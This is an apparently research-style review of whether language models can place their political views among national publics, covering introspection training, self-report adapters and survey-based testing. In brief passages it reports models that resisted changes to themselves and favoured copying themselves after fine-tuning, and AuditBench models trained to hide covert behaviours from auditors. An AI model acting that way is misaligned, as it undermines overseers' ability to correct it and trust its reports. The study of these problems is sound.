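The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that there may be nothing wrong with this reasoning. Dawes (1999) later complained that even some psychology professors don't understand that a single observation is evidence of how common something is, and that psychologists have called this inference a "false consensus effect" when the observation is about oneself. If you draw one blue chip from an urn of unknown contents, you should raise your estimate of how many chips are blue. Your own opinion is also a draw from the population, and usually the easiest one to get.

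The size of the justified gap follows from Bayes's rule. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, a person considers every possible level of support equally likely. After seeing n people's answers, their own included, of which k are in favour, their best estimate of support is

estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

If people know only their own answer, those in favour should estimate support at 2/3 and those against at 1/3. This 33-point gap is nearly twice the one Ross and colleagues found, so a gap alone doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. But the gap should shrink quickly as people learn other people's answers. If two people disagree but know the same 20 other answers, their estimates should differ by 1/23, or about 4 points.

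Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept Dawes's point and try to separate fair use of one's own view from overuse. They take a person's estimate of agreement with each of many statements, subtract the actual level of agreement, and correlate these errors with the person's own answers. In their example, a person likes actors A, B and C but not D. The actual share of people who like each actor is 70% for A and B and 30% for C and D. If the person guesses 80% for A, B and C and 20% for D, the errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10, and their correlation with the person's tastes is 0.66. More cautious guesses of 60% and 40% would follow the same tastes but give a correlation of −0.17, so only the first set of guesses relies too heavily on personal taste.

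In the main experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, then estimated how many adults would agree with each. The average correlation was 0.16. The correlation did not fall when Krueger and Clement warned students about the bias, showed them the correct figure after every estimate, or did both. In another experiment, students learned how one randomly chosen student had answered a single statement. That answer should have counted as much as their own, but their own answer moved their final estimates by 21 points and the other student's moved them by less than 10. In a third experiment, the bias persisted when 20 other people had all given the same answer.

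Dawes was still right that the students' own views were useful evidence. They were only slightly better than chance at judging which statements were more popular (a correlation of 0.07), and the correlation fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. But the students gave their own views too much weight, and those with unusual opinions relied on them as heavily as those with typical ones.

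### Whether the argument holds for a model

A language model can't treat its own answer as a sample of Egyptian opinion, the way a Stanford student can reasonably treat hers as a sample of Stanford students' opinion, because the model isn't a member of any national public. Its answer might still be informative because it learned from text people wrote, but how informative depends on the model and the country. In the Swiss ballots Barmettler studied, GPT-5.4's own votes predicted the results very well, while Grok 4.20's predicted them poorly. Neither record is much evidence of how well the model's views would predict opinion in Egypt, where models' views generally match the public's less well.

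Post-training weakens the argument further, because developers can use it to change a model's opinions without changing anyone else's. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama model on different conversations, its views on immigration changed. If the model had also changed its estimate of public opinion, it would have been treating the choice of training data as evidence about the public.

Models have also read a lot about what people think. Under the formula above, once the answers of 1,000 survey respondents are known, one more answer should change the estimate by only 0.1 of a percentage point. So if a model has learned good survey data on a question, any noticeable effect of its own view on its population estimate is an error. If nobody has surveyed people on the question, the model's own view is a more reasonable starting point, at least for a country whose people it usually agrees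 with.

Models may not project their views onto others the way people do, because every national public is an outside group for a model. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier experiment in which people relied too heavily on their own views when judging the general population and their own gender, but not when judging the other gender.

If a model does project, the error has a predictable direction. Suppose it knows its own answer but moves a share λ of the population onto that answer. In a population where everyone gave the same answer, that answer would be at the 50th percentile, so

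reported position = (1 − λ) × F(x) + λ × 50

With λ = 0.2, the model at the 80th percentile in country B would place itself at 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 and think that 36% of people share its answer, when only 20% do. This simple kind of projection makes a model look more typical than it is but never moves it to the other side of the 50th percentile. It would therefore distort a claim such as "many people agree with me" more than "I am left of most people". A model that flatters itself by claiming to be more balanced than its answers are can also place itself too close to the middle, so one can't tell the cause from a self-placement that is too central.

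### Assigned choices in older models

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four models, now long out of date, on the four stories from 1977. Each model played 40 college students, half Korean and half American, and estimated how many people in general would agree with each student's choice.

Choi and colleagues told each character which option it had picked, because when the models were allowed to choose, they gave nearly the same answer every time, which left no second group to compare. GPT-4, for example, chose to write the paper alone as all 40 students. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in estimated support for an option between characters assigned to it and characters assigned to the alternative. The last row comes from Ross and colleagues' original results.

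| | Term paper | Supermarket | Traffic ticket | Space programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Students in 1977 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 8.9 |

Every model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories, though it was usually smaller than the effect in people. For the space programme story, Choi and colleagues mistakenly give the human gap as 17.2 points, which is the average over all four stories, and conclude that GPT-4 and Llama were at about the human level or above it. The human gap for that story was 8.9 points, so the two models showed about twice the human effect.

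These results are hard to apply to a model's own opinions because the choices were assigned. A model told "you decided to sign" may treat this as evidence of what people do, or it may be playing a student who assumes that others think the same way. Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared where models chose freely and gave both answers, but this covers only a few cases.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the estimates depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an argument against the character's choice in the supermarket story, the gap reversed, from 25.5 to −29.5 points for Claude and from 40.5 to −33.0 for Mixtral. The models gave higher popularity estimates to whichever option the latest argument in the prompt supported. Even an irrelevant argument raised Llama's gap from 1 to 37. When models had to reason and then check their reasoning, Claude's gap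 almost disappeared but GPT-4's tripled. Self-placements late in a conversation may therefore be less reliable, because a model that has just defended its view at length may overestimate how many people hold it.

### Agreeing, and thinking that most people agree

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, come closer to the question by using models' own answers. They took 4,407 everyday statements, ranging from plain facts to sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They had 35 models and 2,046 people say whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own answer matches the human majority's. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is

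commonsense score = √(consensus × awareness)

The average overall score was about 72%, and 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral 8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. A model's answers to the two questions differed only about 10% of the time, so the models usually predicted that most people shared their view. In one exception, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying about success but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it.

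By a rough calculation, a typical model recognized fewer than one in five of its minority positions. Most models' consensus and awareness scores were nearly equal. With both at about 72%, a typical model was in the minority on 28% of statements. If it had always known this, its own answer would have differed from its prediction of the majority's answer on 28% of statements, but the two differed on only 10%. For the scores to be equal, the model must have correctly seen itself in the minority on about 5% of statements and wrongly thought so on another 5%.

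Some of those minority positions may not be real, because only about 23 people rated each statement and a close majority could easily have gone the other way with different raters. Statements about grains of sand and accountants are also quite different from survey questions about abortion, and most of the models tested are old.

Even if models fail to recognize most of their minority positions as such, projection isn't the only possible cause. A person who projects starts with an opinion and assumes that others share it. Because a language model learned to predict what people write, it could just as easily start from what people usually say and give that as its own answer. Nguyen and colleagues' data don't show which explanation is right. Retraining a model to change its opinion could help, because a matching change in its estimate of public opinion would point to projection.

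Models' estimates of American politicians' popularity are similarly ambiguous. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates with polls from the 2024 presidential election. Many models estimated that 60 to 80% of Americans, or even more, viewed Kamala Harris favourably, when the polls showed a nearly even split. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10%, and were overestimates against some polls and underestimates against others. One would expect this pattern from left-leaning models that project their views onto the public. But the researchers measured only the models' estimates of public opinion, not the models' own views, and they point out that lopsided training data could have the same effect.

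### Asking models where they stand

No published study appears to have asked models where their views fall among the people of several countries and then scored the replies against survey percentiles. Nor does any appear to have asked models which country they most resemble and checked the answer against measured alignment. Wedgwood and colleagues had four recent models' answers with no country named, the models' forecasts for 13 countries, and the survey results, which is nearly everything such a test would need. But they did not ask any model to compare its answer with a country's.

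*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It used a standard survey question to ask ChatGPT where it would place itself on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). ChatGPT replied that, judging by the values in its responses, it would be centre-left, "around 3 or 4". The direction matches what most audits have found. But a number on this scale isn't a percentile, because a 4 can be well to the left of one country's population and close to the middle of another's.

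A model's political label for itself is also hard to check against its answers to specific questions, and people's labels don't exactly match their answers either. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), where Americans placed themselves politically predicted their policy views well, but those views were slightly more liberal than their labels. A model that calls itself centre-left but gives answers somewhat further to the left may be making an error that is fairly common among people. It would be fairer to compare its answers with those of people who chose the same label than to expect a perfect match.

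Like an overall ideology score, a single self-placement can hide strong positions on particular issues. On the scale that Aldahoul and colleagues used, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's positions on nine groups of issues ran from −0.21 to 0.99. It was clearly to the left of the median voter on three groups, level or nearly level on five, and far to the right on gun control and policing, where it was level with the average strong Republican. Describing Claude as "centre-left" might be fair on average, but it would mislead a user who asked about gun control and policing.

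Characters played by language models may cluster in the middle when they have to choose a number. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) had 791 such characters place themselves on the 1-to-10 left–right scale of a Spanish opinion poll. In one set of 441 characters, 41% answered 5, compared with 22% of real respondents in October 2026. Among the 350 in the other set, only 17% did. This is weak evidence of where a model would place itself, because the answers depended heavily on how the researchers had described the characters, and most of the characters weren't Spanish.

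Other studies are less relevant than they sound because they did not test whether models can accurately place their own views relative to people's. The University of Copenhagen's press release *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots "place themselves" at or to the left of the Danish centre, but the researchers placed them by scoring their answers to a test for election candidates. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), Kennedy, Imani and colleagues had seven small models write Democratic and Republican articles and then pick the ones they preferred, without labels. Phi-4 picked the Democratic article 76% of the time and Command R 52%. These choices measure preference, but not whether the models could report it. Vaugrante and colleagues did ask models to place themselves on scales from 0 to 10, but these ran from good to evil or from honest to dishonest, and the study had no human answers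 for comparison.

Psychologists also study *overplacement*, the tendency to rank oneself too highly against others. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) adapted this idea to language models by comparing a model's confidence in its own answers with its confidence when playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The comparison concerns ability rather than opinion, and the same model plays all the "others".

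### Claims to be neutral

Language models often decline to place themselves politically when asked. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, note that ChatGPT says it holds no political views. They told it about a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. When ChatGPT knew nothing about the user, its answers were closest in wording to those it gave one of the users with Democratic opinions. Similar wording is a crude measure of similar politics, and eight questions are very few, but the result is in tension with ChatGPT's claim to have no political views.

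Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let two older models answer 105 political prompts freely and counted declining to answer as a separate category. They found that the models often avoided taking a position instead of leaning to one side. When a model that behaves this way says "I don't take sides", it accurately describes its conduct, whichever side it would choose if forced to.

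"Neutral" can also mean "in the centre", and whether a model is in the centre depends on what it is measured against. Barmettler's models were centrist on the Swiss ballots but significantly to the left in nine of the Smartvote questionnaire's 13 policy areas. The middle of an answer scale is also not necessarily the middle of a population. A model exactly between "somewhat disagree" and "somewhat agree" would be at the 35th percentile in the invented country A and at the 70th in country B.

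## Training a model to place itself accurately

Blandfort and Pawar point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that ordinary training never rewards a model for describing its own tendencies correctly, so poor self-descriptions may partly reflect a lack of practice. Developers could give the model that practice, teach it more about public opinion, or let it look up the relevant figures. Researchers have tried versions of each, though seldom with political opinions.

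### Teaching a model about its own answers

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned open models from four families on records of the models' own behaviour. The records came from yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, which did not overlap with the tests in their main study. They built three training sets from this kind of record.

One set of training examples teaches a model its own answer rates. Each example shows the model several questions of the same kind and asks how many times out of 100 it would say yes to questions like these. The correct reply is the rate the researchers measured for that model, such as 83. The examples never name the category, so the model has to infer what the questions have in common.

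Another set of examples trains the model to state how many more or fewer times it would say yes than a typical language model would. The examples otherwise look the same. The correct reply is the model's own count minus the average count for several other models. If it says yes 66 times and the others average 83, it should reply −17.

The remaining set follows Binder and colleagues' method. Each of its 30,000 examples shows one prompt and asks about a property of the model's response, such as its second word.

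Training a model to predict how its answers differ from those of other models comes closest to training self-placement. A developer could replace the other models with a human population, such as the people of Egypt, and train the model to report how far its answers lie from theirs. Percentiles could be used just as easily. These labels contain only what is particular to the model, whereas a model trained to predict its plain rate of yes answers can do fairly well by learning how often models in general say yes.

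To score the training on rates, Blandfort and Pawar used a measure that varies widely between models, the gap in a model's answers between questions where "yes" affirms a trait and questions where "no" does. If a model affirms the trait in 80% of the first kind but only 60% of the second, its gap is 0.20. They compared predicted and measured gaps in 40 categories held out of training. The table gives the correlations, and its last column shows how much the measured gaps changed.

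| Model | Before training: match with own behaviour | After training: match with new behaviour | After training: match with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Llama's gap moved by 27 percentage points, and Gemma's by only 5.

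### A moving target

The models learned from records of how they behaved before training, so any change in behaviour made those records out of date. This made almost no difference for Gemma and DeepSeek, which changed little. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new, so it was partly describing an earlier version of itself. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, but their figures seem to show the opposite, since Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour much better than its old. Perhaps the training moved Llama's behaviour towards its descriptions, but the correlations can't show whether it did.

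Opinions could move in the same way. Suppose a model somewhat disagrees with the statement used for the invented country A, which puts it at the 22.5th percentile, and its developer trains it to report that figure. If the training also leads the model to somewhat agree, its actual position becomes the 55th percentile. The model still reports 22.5, as it was trained to do, so its report is 32.5 points too low.

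One remedy is to measure the trained model, train the original model again on the new measurements, and continue until the behaviour stops changing. If M₀ is the original model and Mₖ the model after k rounds, then

Mₖ₊₁ = M₀ trained on the measured behaviour of Mₖ

When Mₖ₊₁ behaves just as Mₖ did, the procedure has reached a *fixed point*, and the model has learned to describe its current behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round, which brought Gemma close to a fixed point. Llama might never reach one, because each new round could change its behaviour again.

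Training a model on descriptions of itself can change its views, even when the descriptions contain no goals or preferences. After Hao and Ho fine-tuned models on such descriptions, some became more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of making copies of themselves.

Rewarding accurate self-knowledge brings another risk, because a model can earn the reward by becoming easier to predict. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small models to recognize which trivia questions they could answer. If they had rewarded only correct self-assessment, a model could have answered every question wrongly and always reported that it didn't know. They therefore rewarded correct answers as well:

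| | Model said it knew | Model said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | 1 point |

They measured self-knowledge with a statistic from psychology,

d′ = z(share of correct answers it said it knew) − z(share of wrong answers it said it knew)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. A score of 0 is chance. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said it knew the answer to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.29. Afterwards the shares were about 71% and 31%, for a d′ of 1.02. Its accuracy rose too, from 36% to 51%.

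A model rewarded only for accurate self-placement might drift towards the opinions that are easiest to place, for example by giving the same answer every time to a question where its answers used to vary. Because opinion questions have no correct answer to reward, the developer would have to penalize changes in the model's opinions, much as Tang and colleagues limited drift when they trained models to report on their own neurons.

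### Gains that don't spread

Training on single responses made the models more accurate about single responses, but how well they described their general tendencies changed little. On prompts from categories outside the training data, Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always guessing the most common answer. The average correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. In the other three model families, accuracy on single responses rose by between 9 and 36 percentage points, while the correlation for general self-reports changed by no more than 0.07 in either direction.

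Training on rates and differences did improve some general self-reports. In the test of demographic bias, Gemma's self-reports at first had no correlation with its behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.41 after training on rates and to 0.64 after training on differences. Some of this improvement came about because training made Gemma behave more like other models, which would help anyone predict it. Blandfort and Pawar correct for this with

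self-specific gain = rise in the self-report's correlation − rise in the correlation of other models' average behaviour

This leaves Gemma with a gain of 0.29 from training on rates and 0.40 from training on differences. The corresponding figures are 0.09 and 0.11 for Llama, and 0.14 and −0.04 for DeepSeek. Training on differences is therefore not reliably better, even though it more closely resembles self-placement. Neither kind of training consistently improved predictions about exam accuracy or about giving in to users.

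Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that they have not yet tested. Training a model to report a single answer only requires connecting the report to something the network already computes, but training it to report a rate over many questions can do little more than link kinds of question to numbers, which is closer to memorizing a table. If they are right, developers should find it easier to teach a model where it stands on one survey question than where it stands overall, and training on immigration questions may not improve its self-placement on abortion.

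### Reporting what drives a choice

An experiment on two older models gave more encouraging results. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, who always preferred the option with the higher score:

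score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each *a* is an attribute's value on a common scale, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. The models received 50 choices per character but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, so the fine-tuned models can't have relied on common sense about flats. The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

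This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This matters for self-placement because a model's opinions on taxes or abortion also come from its ordinary training. However, common sense is a more plausible explanation here. The models had to decide which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and another model might have stated the resulting weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models were introspecting.

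Like an answer rate, a weight describes many choices at once, so it's surprising that this training carried over to new cases when Blandfort and Pawar's mostly didn't. This is possibly because Plunkett and colleagues showed the model an actual pair of options whenever they asked for its weights, so the network may have been weighing the attributes while it produced the report. A developer who wants accurate self-placements should perhaps include the survey question when asking the model for its position.

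### Telling accurate reports apart from the inside

Accurate reports can appear without training in reporting. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and tested them at several points during training. Early on, Qwen3 32B chose much as its characters should (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, its choices had improved only a little, to 0.92, but the correlation between its stated weights and its choices had risen to 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well without learning to report accurately.

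Where the preferences are in the network seems to matter. In the later version of the 32B model, they were five or six layers nearer the start than in the earlier version. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use it only if it is available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14B model that had reported poorly when they trained all 40. Its reports became much more accurate.

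The researchers call a report *faithful* if it matches the model's behaviour, and *grounded* if the process it describes actually causes that behaviour. To look for grounding, they made 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, and both chose well. The one that started from the early version of the 32B model reported inaccurately, while the one that started from the later version reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

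This test doesn't depend on a report's content, so it could in principle help with claims that nobody can check. For now, it can only distinguish groups of models. The faithful models' scores varied enough (standard deviation 0.26) to overlap with the unfaithful models' scores, so a low score is weak evidence against any single model. All the faithful models were also built from one version of Qwen and all the unfaithful ones from another, so some of the difference may come from the versions.

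### Adapters for self-description

Developers can also put the skill of self-description into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach or remove, and leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter across these variants to make each one describe its own behaviour, and trained it further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

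The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. Some of the behaviours are political, such as opposing AI regulation or subtly promoting Russia's interests. An AI investigator identified the behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, and 53% of the time with the next best tool.

An adapter largely avoids the moving-target problem because the auditor attaches it only to obtain a report, and users still get answers from the unchanged model. But it works best on behaviours that set a variant apart from the original model. Shenoy and colleagues took two models that already had a hidden behaviour and trained a new adapter on variants of each. With the adapter attached, the models named the behaviour in 8% and 10% of their responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the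 behaviour after training the adapter. A chatbot's usual political lean would be present from the start, so the adapter might often miss it. Attaching the adapter to the original model also produced many false reports of behaviours from the training examples.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested this kind of adapter on seven versions of Qwen3 14B with hidden behaviours. Depending on the behaviour, either all of the models' reports identified it correctly or none did. When none did, more than 95% of the reports described a wrong behaviour.

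Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its hidden behaviour. They record the model's activations on that data, subtract its activations on neutral prompts, and train the adapter to keep the resulting pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. They also train the adapter to make the model describe the behaviour instead of performing it, since a model that has learned to switch to French might otherwise start writing in French. In their tests, this method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

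A developer could use such an adapter to check whether a new batch of training data had given a model a political lean. It would be much less useful for a lean that comes from a model's whole training, because there would be no particular data set to extract the pattern from. The developer would also still have to compare a report such as "I favour one party" with what people think.

### Training on survey data

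Teaching a model about the public has a major advantage over teaching it about itself, because training can change the model's own views but can't change what Egyptians, for example, think.

Developers still have to decide whether to train the model to state what percentage of people would give each answer or to answer as individual respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after post-training, using 59 economic questions from Pew. Post-training made the models worse at answering as individuals but generally better at stating percentages. The post-trained OLMo 3.1 32B had an average error of 0.35 steps on a four-step scale when it stated percentages and 0.64 when it answered as individuals. Assuming an even spread of answers gave an error of 0.58. An assistant that needs to locate its views should therefore probably learn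 to state percentages.

Training a model on individual answers can improve its predictions but make it badly understate how much people in a country differ. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from twelve countries. Each example described a person in about sixty words and asked for that person's answer to one question. On new questions, the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the real one, and for Nigeria it was just 11%. Sampling the answers more randomly didn't restore the spread.

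One would expect this from training for accuracy. When a description doesn't reveal how a person will answer, the best guess is the most common answer among similar people, so minority answers disappear from the predictions. In Ziaei's data, always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models. If a model predicted Nigerians' answers this way, its predictions would show nearly everyone there agreeing. It would then place itself near the 50th percentile if its own answer matched the most common one, and near 0 or 100 if it didn't.

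Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven older models on whole distributions instead. Their data covered 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. For each question and country, the training reduces

loss = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the share of people who chose an option, q is the model's token probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options. The loss is 0 when the two distributions match, and it is especially large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

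On countries or questions outside the training data, training raised the average similarity between Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer distributions and the real ones from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the improvement didn't depend on which country the prompt named. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79, so it had mainly learned how survey answers tend to be spread. New questions were also harder than new countries. For eight African countries, including Egypt, the model scored 0.88 on questions it had seen in training and 0.78 on others.

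Larger survey data sets may help. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) used one 6.5 times the size of earlier ones and reduced the error for population subgroups by 32% to 46% compared with the best existing methods.

Survey training could still change the views that the model is meant to locate. Cao and colleagues adjust token probabilities, which also determine a model's own answers. A model that has learned to answer as people in 46 countries do might start to answer differently when the prompt names no country, so the developer would need to measure the model's position again after training.

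Correcting the model's estimates afterwards avoids this, because the model doesn't change. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted simple regressions that convert a model's percentage for an option into a more realistic one. If a model estimates that 60% of people trust doctors a lot and the survey figure is 25%, that pair becomes a training example for the regression. Across 15 models and three surveys, alignment scores rose by an average of 16 points out of 100, and between one and ten survey distributions could be enough to fit the correction. Scores rose less when models wrote out the distributions as percentages, from about 80 to 85 for five leading models. The regression uses only the percentage, not the question, so it can correct a general tendency to exaggerate but not a mistaken belief about Egypt. For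 some groups, it made the estimates worse.

### Looking up the answer

An assistant could also place itself using two tables. One would hold its own answers to survey questions, which the developer had measured in fresh conversations, and the other would hold each country's survey results. The assistant could then calculate its percentile without having to remember or predict anything.

Models can probably use such tables well, since they placed political parties far more accurately when the prompt included the correct values. Finding the right row may be harder, because a user's question about "letting in more people" might match several survey questions about immigration with quite different results.

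A model doesn't appear to use any special self-knowledge when it reads its own record. Blandfort and Pawar's models made no better use of their own records than of each other's, even when told whose record they were reading. By the usual definition, a look-up is accurate reporting but not self-knowledge, because any other model could read the same tables and give the same answer. In Atkinson and colleagues' terms, the report would be faithful but poorly grounded. If the developer retrained the model and its opinions changed, it would keep reporting the old position until someone updated the table.

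A user who wants to know whether a view is common in Japan has little reason to care whether the model introspects or reads its position from a table. A percentile from a recent table is more useful than an introspective guess, and the assistant can state when the model's answers and the survey answers were collected. An auditor has more reason to care, because a model that only reads from a table can't reveal a lean that nobody has measured. The table also leaves out the effect of the conversation, so the answer a user has just received may differ from the one on record.

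The assistant could fill some of these gaps by sending the survey question to a fresh copy of itself several times and counting the answers. This would work for questions missing from the table, would always describe the current model, and could show how far the assistant's answer in the present conversation differs from its usual one. This is still measurement, and another assistant with access to the same model could do it equally well. The assistant would still need a survey, or a good estimate, to know how people in Japan had answered.

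## Testing whether a self-placement is accurate

Nobody seems to have tested self-placement directly, so the design below is a proposal that combines methods from published studies. With 60 questions and six countries, it would take roughly 15,000 requests to the model. Babu and colleagues made about 227,000 for their study of self-descriptions, so cost is not an obstacle.

### Questions and answers

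The test needs questions with ordered answers and the same wording in every country, such as those in the World Values Survey. It should include questions on which leading models disagree and questions on which the tested model departs from its usual lean. Otherwise a model could do well just by knowing that chatbots tend to be liberal.

Babu and colleagues tried 200 questions on six models, presenting the two options in both orders. They kept a question only if at least five of the six models mostly chose the same answer in either order, which excluded 90 questions. A test of self-placement should include questions like these 90 but score them separately, because users will also ask about topics on which a model has no firm view.

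The tester then asks the model each question about 100 times, each in a fresh conversation, and reverses the answer scale in half of them. The tester keeps the language, instructions and model version the same, and leaves any description of the user out of the prompt, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that one sentence about the user can change the answers a lot. The company running the model should also stay the same. When Babu and colleagues used one version of a model through two providers, its majority answers agreed on only 92.5% of questions.

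### The true percentile and its margin of error

For each survey respondent, the tester calculates s, the share of the model's answers that are higher on the scale than the respondent's own, with ties counting half. The average of s over all n respondents is the model's percentile position as a share, F, and its standard error is

standard error = √[(average of s² − F²) / n]

The model that says "somewhat agree" 70% of the time and "somewhat disagree" 30% of the time is at 72.5 in the invented country B. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±2.1 points.

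That figure assumes a simple random sample, and weighting makes the real margin larger. Pew's August 2026 survey had 5,166 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points, about what a simple random sample of 3,750 would give. A similar reduction in effective sample size in country B would raise the margin to ±2.5. The model's answers add uncertainty too, because a finite number of them only approximates the 70/30 split.

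| Source of error in the true position | Size in the example |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,000 people, with weighting | ±2.5 points |
| Only 20 answers from the model | ±5.0 points |
| 100 answers from the model | ±2.2 points |
| Survey and 100 model answers together | ±3.3 points |
| Opinion change since the survey | Depends on the question, sometimes over 20 points |
| People who never respond, translation, interviewer effects | Unknown |

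For small groups, such as the youngest adults in Pew's survey, the survey error dominates. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, show how to reduce such errors by adding a model's predictions for many more people:

estimate = λ × (predictions for many people) + [real answers − λ × (predictions for the same respondents)]

Each term is the percentile position calculated from those answers. The part in brackets corrects for bias in the predictions, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on them. With a well-chosen λ and a large enough sample, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the survey alone. The predictions should not come from the model being tested, because any remaining bias could favour it.

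The age of a survey can matter far more than its size. In 2022, 83% of Canadians called the United States a reliable partner, and now 35% do. Assuming everyone else disagreed, a model that answers "reliable" was at percentile 58.5 in 2022 and is at 82.5 now. Scoring a correct self-placement today against the 2022 survey would therefore show a 24-point error.

The prompt should therefore ask about a particular survey, such as the World Values Survey in Egypt in 2018, instead of about "Egyptians". This makes the question fair, but it doesn't test whether the model knows what Egyptians think today. Testing that requires a second set of questions from recent polls.

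Recent polls also help rule out memorized results. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models' numerical forecasts only on questions whose answers became known after the models' documented knowledge cutoffs. If a model places itself much more accurately on old survey questions than on new ones about similar topics, it may have memorized published tables.

### Asking for a percentile and a range

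The tester asks for the self-placement in a separate conversation so that neither answer influences the other. The tester shows the model the survey question, names the country and year, and explains percentile position. The model then estimates where its usual answers fall and gives an 80% interval, a range it rates as 80% likely to contain the true position.

The prompt should state the 80% explicitly. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for ranges without specifying a confidence level, 68% of the ranges contained the true value. Changing only a few words in the prompt to ask for 90% intervals raised this to 75%, still well short of 90%.

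The tester should also ask the model which side of the middle it is on, which is a simpler question than its percentile. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models trained on wrong trivia answers rated themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words and as least harmful when giving a number. A model might similarly place itself correctly to the left of most Canadians and still give a poor percentile.

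### Scoring the ranges

*Coverage* is the share of a model's intervals that contain the true position:

coverage = (intervals containing the true position) / (all intervals)

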